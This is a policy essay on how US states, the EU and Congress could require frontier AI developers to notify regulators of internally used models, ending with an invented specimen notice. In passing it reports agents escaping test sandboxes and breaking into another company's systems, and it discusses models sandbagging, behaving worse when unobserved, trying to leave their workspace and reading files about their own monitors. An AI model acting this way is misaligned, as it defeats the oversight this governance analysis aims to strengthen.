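Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it with California and New York as states that have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike the other two, the Illinois bill, SB 315, requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. California and New York accept a company's summary with no independent way to check it. An auditor could find out whether the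 company carried out the internal reviews that its framework promises. But audits happen only periodically, and the state may still not know about a secret model after an auditor learns of it.

### Europe's notification, and who must send it

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring notice about a specific model. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk" (risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market). The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the test or of knowing that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty can arise before training has finished.

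On paper, then, a European official could learn of a model before the company's own staff begin to use it. But the Act mainly regulates products. It covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, and its definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that this exclusion applies to an internal model.

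Kwon and Casper think that most internally deployed models are still covered. They rely on the Act's rules for AI systems, meaning models combined with the software that makes them usable. A company puts a system "into service" if it supplies the system for its own use. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Internal deployment nearly always involves building the model into a system, because engineers have to connect it to tools, code and company servers. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is product work.

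The best reply is in the same recital, which says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could cite that exception, but the recital then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which the Commission could cite in response.

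Kwon and Casper have the stronger argument when a model does a large share of a company's work. When AI writes most of the production code, as it does at Anthropic, it is hard to argue that the model is not essential to the company's products. Their argument is weaker for a prototype that a few researchers use in tests. The system also has to go into service in the EU, so a developer whose staff used a new model only in California could say that nothing had happened there. No court has settled these questions, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

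### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Companies were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026.

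The Code requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also reassess after certain events, for instance when they give the model more computing power or additional tools, whereas the American states mostly rely on fixed schedules. Event-based assessment suits internal models better, since a change in permissions can matter as much as a new training run.

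A signatory must give the Commission a Model Report, a detailed document containing test results and a description of the model's capabilities, only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper found that regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, a high-level account of its procedures. Even an excellent framework could fail to reveal that the company had a new model.

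The Code's incident rules cover more than the American ones. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, even if the model was never for sale. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in looks much more like a serious cybersecurity breach than anything on California's list. Reports must include the chain of events and the root cause, with updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. These reports would give the Commission a good account of an internal model after it had caused harm.

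### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Companies have few duties at the federal level, though they have made promises. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on the training of very powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. In early June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported.

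The order ties this testing to a planned release. A company that intends to sell a model can submit it beforehand, so the government learns that the model exists perhaps some weeks before the public does. A company with no plans to release a model has no reason to submit it. The government has not published its framework for the tests, so it is hard to know how early they begin.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill that would require government approval before release, and says it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But this pressure works because companies want to sell their models, so the government has much less hold over a model that a company is content to use only internally.

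The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is broader. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the six companies involved as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

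These steps concern how a company runs itself, so they could affect undisclosed models from the start. An auditor with proper access would probably come across one. But none of the announced deadlines covers telling the government about such a model, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. If the administration wanted a notice, the standards due in January would be a natural place to add it.

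### Four proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's quarterly summaries would continue. A fourth text, which Anthropic drafted and circulated privately, has no sponsor. The four proposals treat internal use very differently.

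Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's name. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, as the states do. But it also requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model". This requirement omits the word "extensively", so a company could not skip the review on the grounds that only a few people would use the model.

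The same text drops the injury requirement for two kinds of critical safety incident. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, and so would any unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its July escape was not a loss of control. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, confirms that frameworks must address internal-use decisions. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also describes a public registry of large developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

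Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), notes that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including its use inside the company. This is a strong power, but to use it the secretary would need to know the model existed. The July text covers internal models less well. It treats a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and deployment involves third parties, so a company could give an internal model new tools and permissions without triggering that definition. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

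Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service listed on December 3, would create a licensing system. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test it. For models being released, that is stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would add little oversight of models used only internally, unless other provisions covered them, and it might give a cautious developer a reason to keep its best model internal for longer.

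The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. A company could hardly have a model tested without revealing that it exists, so this would give the government prior notice as well as the chance to test the model.

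The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of the developer's research. These powers concern work that happens almost entirely out of public view. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI.

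The drawback is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing of internal models would start in mid-2028. The bill has one Republican backer, and passage is far from certain.

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a second-hand account, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Because the draft mentions use as well as release, it could presumably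 apply to an internal model.

Under this draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government would therefore hear little about internal models except in emergencies. Officials would surely have wanted to know about Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but a model with such skills may not pose an imminent risk if its developer handles it carefully.

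*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. That wording matters here because a broad override of state laws could have ended the quarterly summaries without replacing them with a federal notice.

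### Three gaps, a year later

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. The laws were unclear about whether they covered internal deployment. Companies had to assess their models at fixed points, even though the models changed continually. Regulators also lacked the information to know which internal systems existed.

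The scope of enacted law has hardly improved since then. Neither California nor New York has yet defined "extensively", and nobody has tested the European argument in court. The improvements are in bills. The July FRONTIER text covers any decision to use a model internally, and the SAFE AI draft explicitly mentions internal deployment.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with fixed dates by imagining a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different system, yet the company owes no disclosure in between if its own criteria treat each small change as immaterial. Europe's event-based rules help somewhat, but there too the company judges whether a change is material. No law passed since January has taken that judgment away from the company. The SAFE AI draft proposes that evaluators work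 inside the company, where they could see the changes themselves. Kwon and Casper cite a precedent in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

The lack of information is the hardest of these problems to solve because it is circular. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law before demanding its records. With an internal model, the records contain the facts needed to establish this, such as the computing power used in training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, illustrates the problem. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its main sanction, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years with an internal model, and officials would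 have no reason to send the request.

Later measures have narrowed this gap more than any other. From January 2027, New York will know which large developers operate there, which solves the problem of identifying companies. Illinois's audits and the auditors hired under the White House Accord will bring outsiders into contact with internal systems. Identifying models remains a problem, because a regulator who knows that OpenAI exists and that an auditor has visited still cannot ask about a prototype nobody has mentioned. Article 52 could reveal its existence in Europe if the Commission's reading of the article prevailed, and a notice modeled on a covert action finding would do so in the United States.

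The table compares the regimes on the features that a covert action finding combines. "None known" means that no such duty appears in the main provisions or in published accounts of them.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Notice before internal use? | Names a specific model? | Signature required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, quarterly summaries of risk | Not required | No |
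| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No, but developers must register first | Not required | None known |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | None known | None known | None known |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Possibly, if the Act covers the model | Yes | None known |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | No, the detailed report is due on market entry | Only in that report or after an incident | None known |
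| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary testing | No, testing precedes release | Yes, if the company submits one | None known |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | None known | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Since revised, not law | No, but the company must review the decision | None known for internal models | None known |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No, approval precedes release | Yes, at release | None known |
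| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, in effect, through testing | Yes, in effect | None known |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, under revision | No, periodic evaluation | Only if an evaluator reports an imminent risk | None known |

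## What should trigger a notice, and what should it say?

Writers on AI policy have suggested four triggers for a notice: a training run above a set amount of computing power, a test score that matches or beats the company's own best, a material change in how far AI automates the company's research, and a new use or permission for a model that staff already have. A law that relied on only one of these would miss something important. Computing power works best for deciding which companies must file. The start of internal use is a better guide to when they must file, and later changes in a model's abilities or permissions should require updates.

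### Training compute

Before a training run begins, a company's engineers can calculate whether it will exceed 10^26 operations. They don't need to test the model or judge how dangerous it is.

But the number is only loosely related to what a model can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, kept the 10^26 threshold in its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, but conceded that more efficient methods may let smaller runs match today's frontier. ARI would have the regulator review the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a finished model can do far more than its training compute suggests if it gets more computing power while it works. A company could therefore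 stay under the threshold and use the computing power it saved to run the model.

Compute is also a poor guide to timing. A run crosses the threshold partway through training, when the model may not yet be useful, and the trigger never fires again. Staff may later use little extra compute to turn the same model into many variants, including one without safeguards.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that defining the frontier too broadly would burden fairly harmless models. This matters less if compute determines only who has to file. ARI would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

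The spending test improves on the revenue test in California and New York. A company with nothing to sell could stay below $500 million in revenue indefinitely, but it can't train frontier models without spending a lot of money. The America First Policy Institute points out that the government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

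In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that a system's abilities also come from computing power and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

### A score at or above the company's own best

Executive Order 14409 told agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's own best score on those tests. Otherwise, it argues, a company could avoid disclosure by altering a model slightly or claiming that it had no plans to release that version.

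The institute offers three ways to apply this threshold:

- **Stretch the voluntary framework.** The order's framework already covers deciding whether models "under development" qualify for government testing. Agencies could interpret this as giving them access as soon as a model matches the company's best.
- **Require access.** The president could order top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies immediately, if the models met the order's definition or probably would if tested.
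- **Require reports.** Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of their best undisclosed models. The reports could include test scores, the computing power devoted to these models, and weaknesses in the models and infrastructure. The president could make this compulsory or voluntary.

Reporting is the closest of these to a covert action notice, because officials learn about the model without receiving it. The institute suspects that knowing about a model may not be enough, since agencies that defend computer networks would also want to use it. Extending the voluntary framework would be the quickest option. Its text was finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but is still unpublished, so the effect of extending it is hard to predict.

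The institute's trigger rises as frontier models improve, so nobody has to keep revising a numerical threshold. It would also cover the first model from a secretive company, which is by definition that company's best. But a weak developer's best model may be harmless, so the trigger would produce some pointless notices. Also requiring models to meet the order's definition, as the compulsory access option does, would mostly fix this.

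The more serious problem is who would run the tests. Because the tests are classified, either the company would need cleared staff or government testers would need access to the model whose existence the notice is supposed to reveal. The institute does not resolve this. A company could also delay a notice by delaying the test, or run the test without the tools that bring out the model's full ability. The model might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

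The tests also cover only hacking, although the institute recommends similar tests for biological weapons and other dangers as those abilities advance. Until then, a model that greatly sped up AI research but was slightly worse at hacking than its predecessor would not count. An older model whose safeguards staff had removed would not count either if a newer one scored higher.

### A material change in the automation of AI research

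Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released its blueprint on August 10, after several cyber incidents involving AI. The blueprint would require a company's safety framework to cover five areas of risk, but it creates a separate disclosure program for only one, the automation of AI research. ARI singles out this area mainly because faster research could bring every other danger sooner and outpace the regulator's review cycle. It also expects human oversight to decline as automation grows. The filings would provide evidence on the disputed question of whether AI that helps build better AI leads to runaway progress or eventually stalls.

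The program copies US securities law. A public company files a quarterly report (10-Q), and an 8-K when something important happens in between. ARI would likewise require AI developers to file quarterly reports, and to report a material shift in research automation within four business days of discovering it.

The quarterly filings would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time AI had replaced, would only supplement these. The company would also report on four aspects of human oversight:

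- whether people can and do step in before the AI's output enters the wider research process
- whether the amount and speed of that output still let a supervisor assess each action properly
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- whether the review rules keep people in material control of autonomous decisions

It would add the share of autonomous outputs that a person had examined. A company whose AI writes most of its code might struggle to pass this demanding test.

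The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would never penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone. That might reassure executives who fear the consequences of a frank notice, but only partly, because the blueprint also gives the government emergency powers to halt a dangerous model.

ARI published a further proposal in October. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) reported that major developers would have to disclose whether they use their own AI to develop new models, and how extensively. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported that the proposal came as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Requiring developers to disclose whether they do this work is useful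 because a company that did none would have to say so, and a false denial is easier to prove than a misleading silence.

The August blueprint's weak point is the word "material". ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which could take years to write them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on a different federal proposal, warned that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. It added that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

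Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard the word would be to apply. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the model made the company's staff four times as productive on average, but Anthropic also concluded that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research. A lawyer could cite the first statement to argue that the word applies, or the second to argue that it doesn't. The model's hacking skills were not a change in research automation, and ARI would deal with them separately by requiring each company to state in its safety framework when it will notify federal authorities about each type of risk.

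A company could evade this trigger by having an employee approve every experiment an AI system proposes and then classifying the work as supervised. ARI's questions about volume and speed would help expose this. A company could also automate so gradually that no single step was material, though the quarterly figures would show the total.

Test scores would be a poor substitute for these figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly from capability tests, may not reflect how much automation is happening. Computing records are better evidence if someone checks them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they divide computing power among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify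 the reports. Audited reports would make ARI's most important figure much harder to fake.

### A new use or permission

A model can become more dangerous without getting smarter, for instance when staff let it change the code that trains its successor. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. They want companies to report new privileged uses even when an earlier safety assessment seems to cover them.

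In their reporting guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari and colleagues consider a system in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. The risk may be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad behavior harder to rule out. Although GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, it would be in scope as OpenAI ran it in July, with reduced safeguards. Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not bring a system into scope.

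The company then checks whether its existing "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, still holds. If the risk has risen, it sends the regulator an update within 14 days. It also files a quarterly report, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

This trigger could easily produce too many notices, because engineers often connect models to new tools. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reportable changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the paperwork. The trigger could also produce too few notices if a company described its first use so broadly, as "research and development", that no later use would count as new.

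A better approach is for the notice to list what the model cannot access. The company would have to file an update if the model later gained access to anything on that list, however small the change seemed. If OpenAI had filed such a notice for its cyber tests and listed control of the package service as off limits, it would have had to file an update once it discovered that the agents had taken the service over, whether or not the takeover counted as a "critical safety incident".

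### How long the regulator would wait

Suppose a company's staff use a model internally for 60 days before its release, starting on a random day of a 90-day quarter. The company reports this use to the regulator in a summary at the end of the quarter, much like the summaries California requires.

If internal use starts in the first 30 days of the quarter, which happens in one case in three, the public release comes before the summary, so the regulator is uninformed for all 60 days. If it starts later, the wait ranges from 60 days down to zero, with an average of 30. The overall average is therefore (1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 30) = 40 days, or two-thirds of the time the model is secret.

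The table compares this with other rules for the same model, assuming that nobody leaks its existence and that each deadline is counted from first use.

| Rule | Days uninformed, out of 60 | Chance that the model is public first |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | 0 | None |
| Four business days | 4 to 6, barring holidays | None |
| 14 days | Up to 14 | None |
| Monthly report | 15 on average | None |
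| Quarterly summary | 40 on average | One in three |

Quarterly summaries are even less useful when companies release models after a shorter period of internal use. If that period lasts *L* days and a quarter lasts *Q* days, with *L* no greater than *Q*, the average wait until the summary or the release, whichever comes first, is *L* − *L*²/(2*Q*) days. The chance that the model is public before the summary is 1 − *L*/*Q*. Maheshwari and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, but that outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks, though staff may have had it longer. If the internal period were 21 days, the model would be public before the summary 77% of the time.

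The example also makes quarterly reporting look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that the summary names the model and that start dates are random. A company that always began internal use on the first day of a quarter and released the model 60 days later would never have an undisclosed model to report.

Most of the benefit comes from replacing the quarterly summary with almost anything faster. The difference between prior notice and notice within four business days is only about a tenth of the secret period, but those days can matter. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on Tuesday, July 7, and the agents escaped the next day. If the restart had triggered a four-business-day deadline, the notice would have been due on Monday, July 13, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Prior notice would have arrived before the escape, but it would have given a regulator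 no particular reason to expect a break-in.

Prior notice, like a finding, also makes managers settle the purpose and the safeguards before staff begin work. But they must write it when they know least about the model. The sensible compromise is a short notice before first use, followed by updates within four business days of any listed change. This is stricter than ARI's rule, which counts its deadline from when the company discovers a shift in automation. That could be weeks after staff begin using the model that caused it.

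### What the company should disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four categories. *Capabilities* includes how a model compares with the company's public ones and what share of the company's internal computing power it uses. *Usage* covers the model's tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work people review. *Safety mitigations* covers the company's safeguards and how the company has tried to defeat them. *Governance* includes who has access to the model, which uses the company forbids, and how the company handles incidents.

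They recognize that companies may resist answering everything, so they pick out four questions that offer a lot of benefit for little trouble:

- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the company's training process does a human expert review, and how?

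Their list works better for a periodic report than for a notice. For example, they considered asking how long each model had been in use but gave that lower priority. The main purpose of a notice is to inform the regulator that a particular model exists, so the date of first use belongs near the top.

The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues calls for a much longer document. A company would examine whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on its own initiative, then ask the same about its employees. It could show a lack of means with tests of dangerous skills, a lack of motive with experiments that tempt the model to misbehave, and a lack of opportunity with limits on access. Arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve, so companies will increasingly have to rely on arguments about motive and opportunity.

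They would accept an internal deployment if it did not add meaningfully to the risk from publicly available AI and other tools. This standard is practical, but it is lenient because the acceptable level of internal risk rises whenever a competitor releases something dangerous.

A full safety case would not fit in a notice, but two of the guide's requirements would. A company should give the strongest argument against its conclusion that the model is safe. It should also explain what it has left out, because otherwise the regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

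The main document should leave out details about insider threats. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend putting these in a separate confidential annex, because an account of how a company vets and monitors staff would help a malicious employee. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might gain access to the reported information. A model that can search company files could find the notice describing its monitors, so the company should store notices where its models can't read them.

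None of this guarantees that a notice is true. Charnock and colleagues admit that an outsider without access to the models can't easily check a report, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can hold their published frameworks against them. That seems optimistic for a company that is racing a competitor and expects no outside testing.

### A specimen notice

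The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Tarrowby AI, Inc. Model T-7, unannounced, no release date set |
| Dates | Filed March 1, 2027. First use planned for March 3, 2027 |
| Purpose | Writing code, designing training experiments, finding flaws in our own software |
| Users | 340 employees, no contractors. Twelve safety testers also have a version that does not refuse harmful requests |
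| Permissions | Reads company code, edits test copies and starts experiments on up to 500 chips. Works for up to eight hours without human direction |
| No access to | The internet, production servers, model weights, monitoring logs, this notice |
| Test results | Completed 61% of our research tasks (our best public model: 44%). Found three unknown flaws in widely used software. Tried to leave its workspace in 2 of 400 trials |
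| Not yet tested | Biological skills. Results due March 19 |
| Safeguards | We log every session, and a second model screens the logs. Engineers review every change to training code and 10% of other changes |
| Strongest reason for concern | T-7 remarked that it might be in a test in a third of trials, so it may behave worse at work |
| Update within four business days if | T-7 gains any access listed above as absent, with or without permission; users exceed 700; we widen its purpose or permissions; we weaken a safeguard; tests reveal a new dangerous ability; or a serious incident occurs |
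| No update needed for | Bug fixes, interface changes, cheaper operation |
| Next full review | Within 90 days |
| Statement | "After reasonable inquiry, we believe these facts are accurate and complete. The safeguards listed will be operating from first use." |
| Signed | Chief executive; officer responsible for the safety framework |

A regulator who received this notice could ask useful questions straight away. Why does Tarrowby need to give 340 people a model that can find unknown flaws in other companies' software? Has Tarrowby told the makers of that software? What happened in the two trials when T-7 tried to leave its workspace?

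Most of the conditions for an update are facts that an engineer could check. The exception is "a new dangerous ability", where the company would still have some room to decide what counts. The limit of 700 users is arbitrary, but it at least prevents an argument about whether use has become "extensive".

### Who should sign

The chief executive should sign the notice, as the president signs a covert action finding, because the signer should be able to stop the deployment. The head of research understands the model better but usually wants to use it as soon as possible. A safety officer may be more cautious but may lack the authority to overrule either of them.

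ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Requiring that officer's signature as well as the chief executive's would make it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody had explained the risks. It would also give the officer some leverage, because refusing to sign would delay the deployment.

The chief executive does not need to sign every update. If a model's permissions change several times in a month, the executive will soon sign without reading. The safety officer could sign routine updates, and the chief executive could sign the first notice, the 90-day review and any update about a serious incident or a new dangerous ability. Both would have to take what they sign seriously if false statements carried a penalty.

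### When internal use begins

Charnock and colleagues think there is probably no natural moment to report on an internal model, because internal models change continuously. They propose a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This avoids having to define a starting date, but it lets the company decide which changes are significant.

The objection accurately describes how companies develop models, but they do make some decisions on particular days, such as opening Mythos Preview to Anthropic's staff. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether they completed external safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment", a question that makes sense only if a company can tell roughly when that stage begins.

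A rule could define first use as the first day someone outside the model's training team can give it work. A company has to grant that access deliberately, and its records should show when it did so. The same notice could cover later versions of the model until one met a condition for an update.

This definition would still miss a model used only by its own team, and a company could call 200 people its "training team". A limit on the number of users would help, but OpenAI's research prototype had few users and still carried out most of the activity in July. The rule should therefore also count any run, including a test, in which a model with reduced safeguards acts as an agent and has tools that could affect systems outside its sandbox if containment failed.

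## What legal power could compel a company to file?

Only a law could compel a company to file a notice, and in the United States that law would almost certainly have to come from Congress. The covert action rules offer little help because they bind part of the government. Congress created the CIA, funds it and can attach conditions to how it spends the money. Section 3093 governs how the president uses an agency and a budget that Congress supplied.

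A private company may train a model or let its staff use one unless the law forbids it, so a duty to file has to come from a statute that regulates the company. An agency cannot create the duty on its own. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation to require approval of models before release. Their argument rests on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Requiring reports is a much smaller use of power, so an existing statute might authorize it, as the Biden administration tried to show in 2023.

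Congress's own authority is fairly secure because it may regulate interstate commerce. A company might object that its internal model is not for sale, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). The Court held that Congress could limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm because such wheat, added together, affected the national market. An AI model that writes the code for products sold across the country is an easier case. Even a developer with no products buys chips and raises money across state lines. Congress could also rely on its defense powers, which support the law that Biden used.

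The statute would still have to define which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would use a company's spending, as ARI would, and point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as institutions. They note that a compute threshold leaves open, for example, whether to count work lost when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. A company that wanted to avoid filing could litigate such questions, but its annual spending is much harder to dispute.

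### The reporting order of 2023

The closest American precedent for a compulsory notice is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected both from attack, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. These requirements applied even if a company never meant to release its model.

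The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for the national defense. The department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act allows the president to "require such reports" as are needed to administer it from any person, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. The department reasoned that because makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how easily an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

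The department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. Their answers have never become public, because the Act bars publication unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. According to FedScoop, the department concluded that such information would be "vital" for checking that models were safe and secure. The department was praising its own program, so this is weak evidence that the filings were useful.

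In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. Every quarter, a company would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. If the department asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to provide it. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would qualify, and that the paperwork would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

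The rule would have worked better as an early warning than California's quarterly summaries, because companies would have had to report their plans. If it had been in force in early 2026, and if training Claude Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to report the run by January 15, more than five weeks before its staff began using the model. But the department would probably have learned of the model's hacking skills only in the spring round of questions, after Anthropic had announced the model.

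President Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and the department had not yet made the rule final.

Executive orders still have advantages. The survey went out in under three months, while Congress has yet to pass any frontier AI law, and no developer appears to have challenged the survey in court. A future president could issue a similar order, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, most of which expires periodically. But without a challenge, no judge ever decided whether a law about military supply covers the safety of commercial AI. The department's reasoning is plausible for a model that finds software flaws, but less convincing for a notice about who reviews a company's training code.

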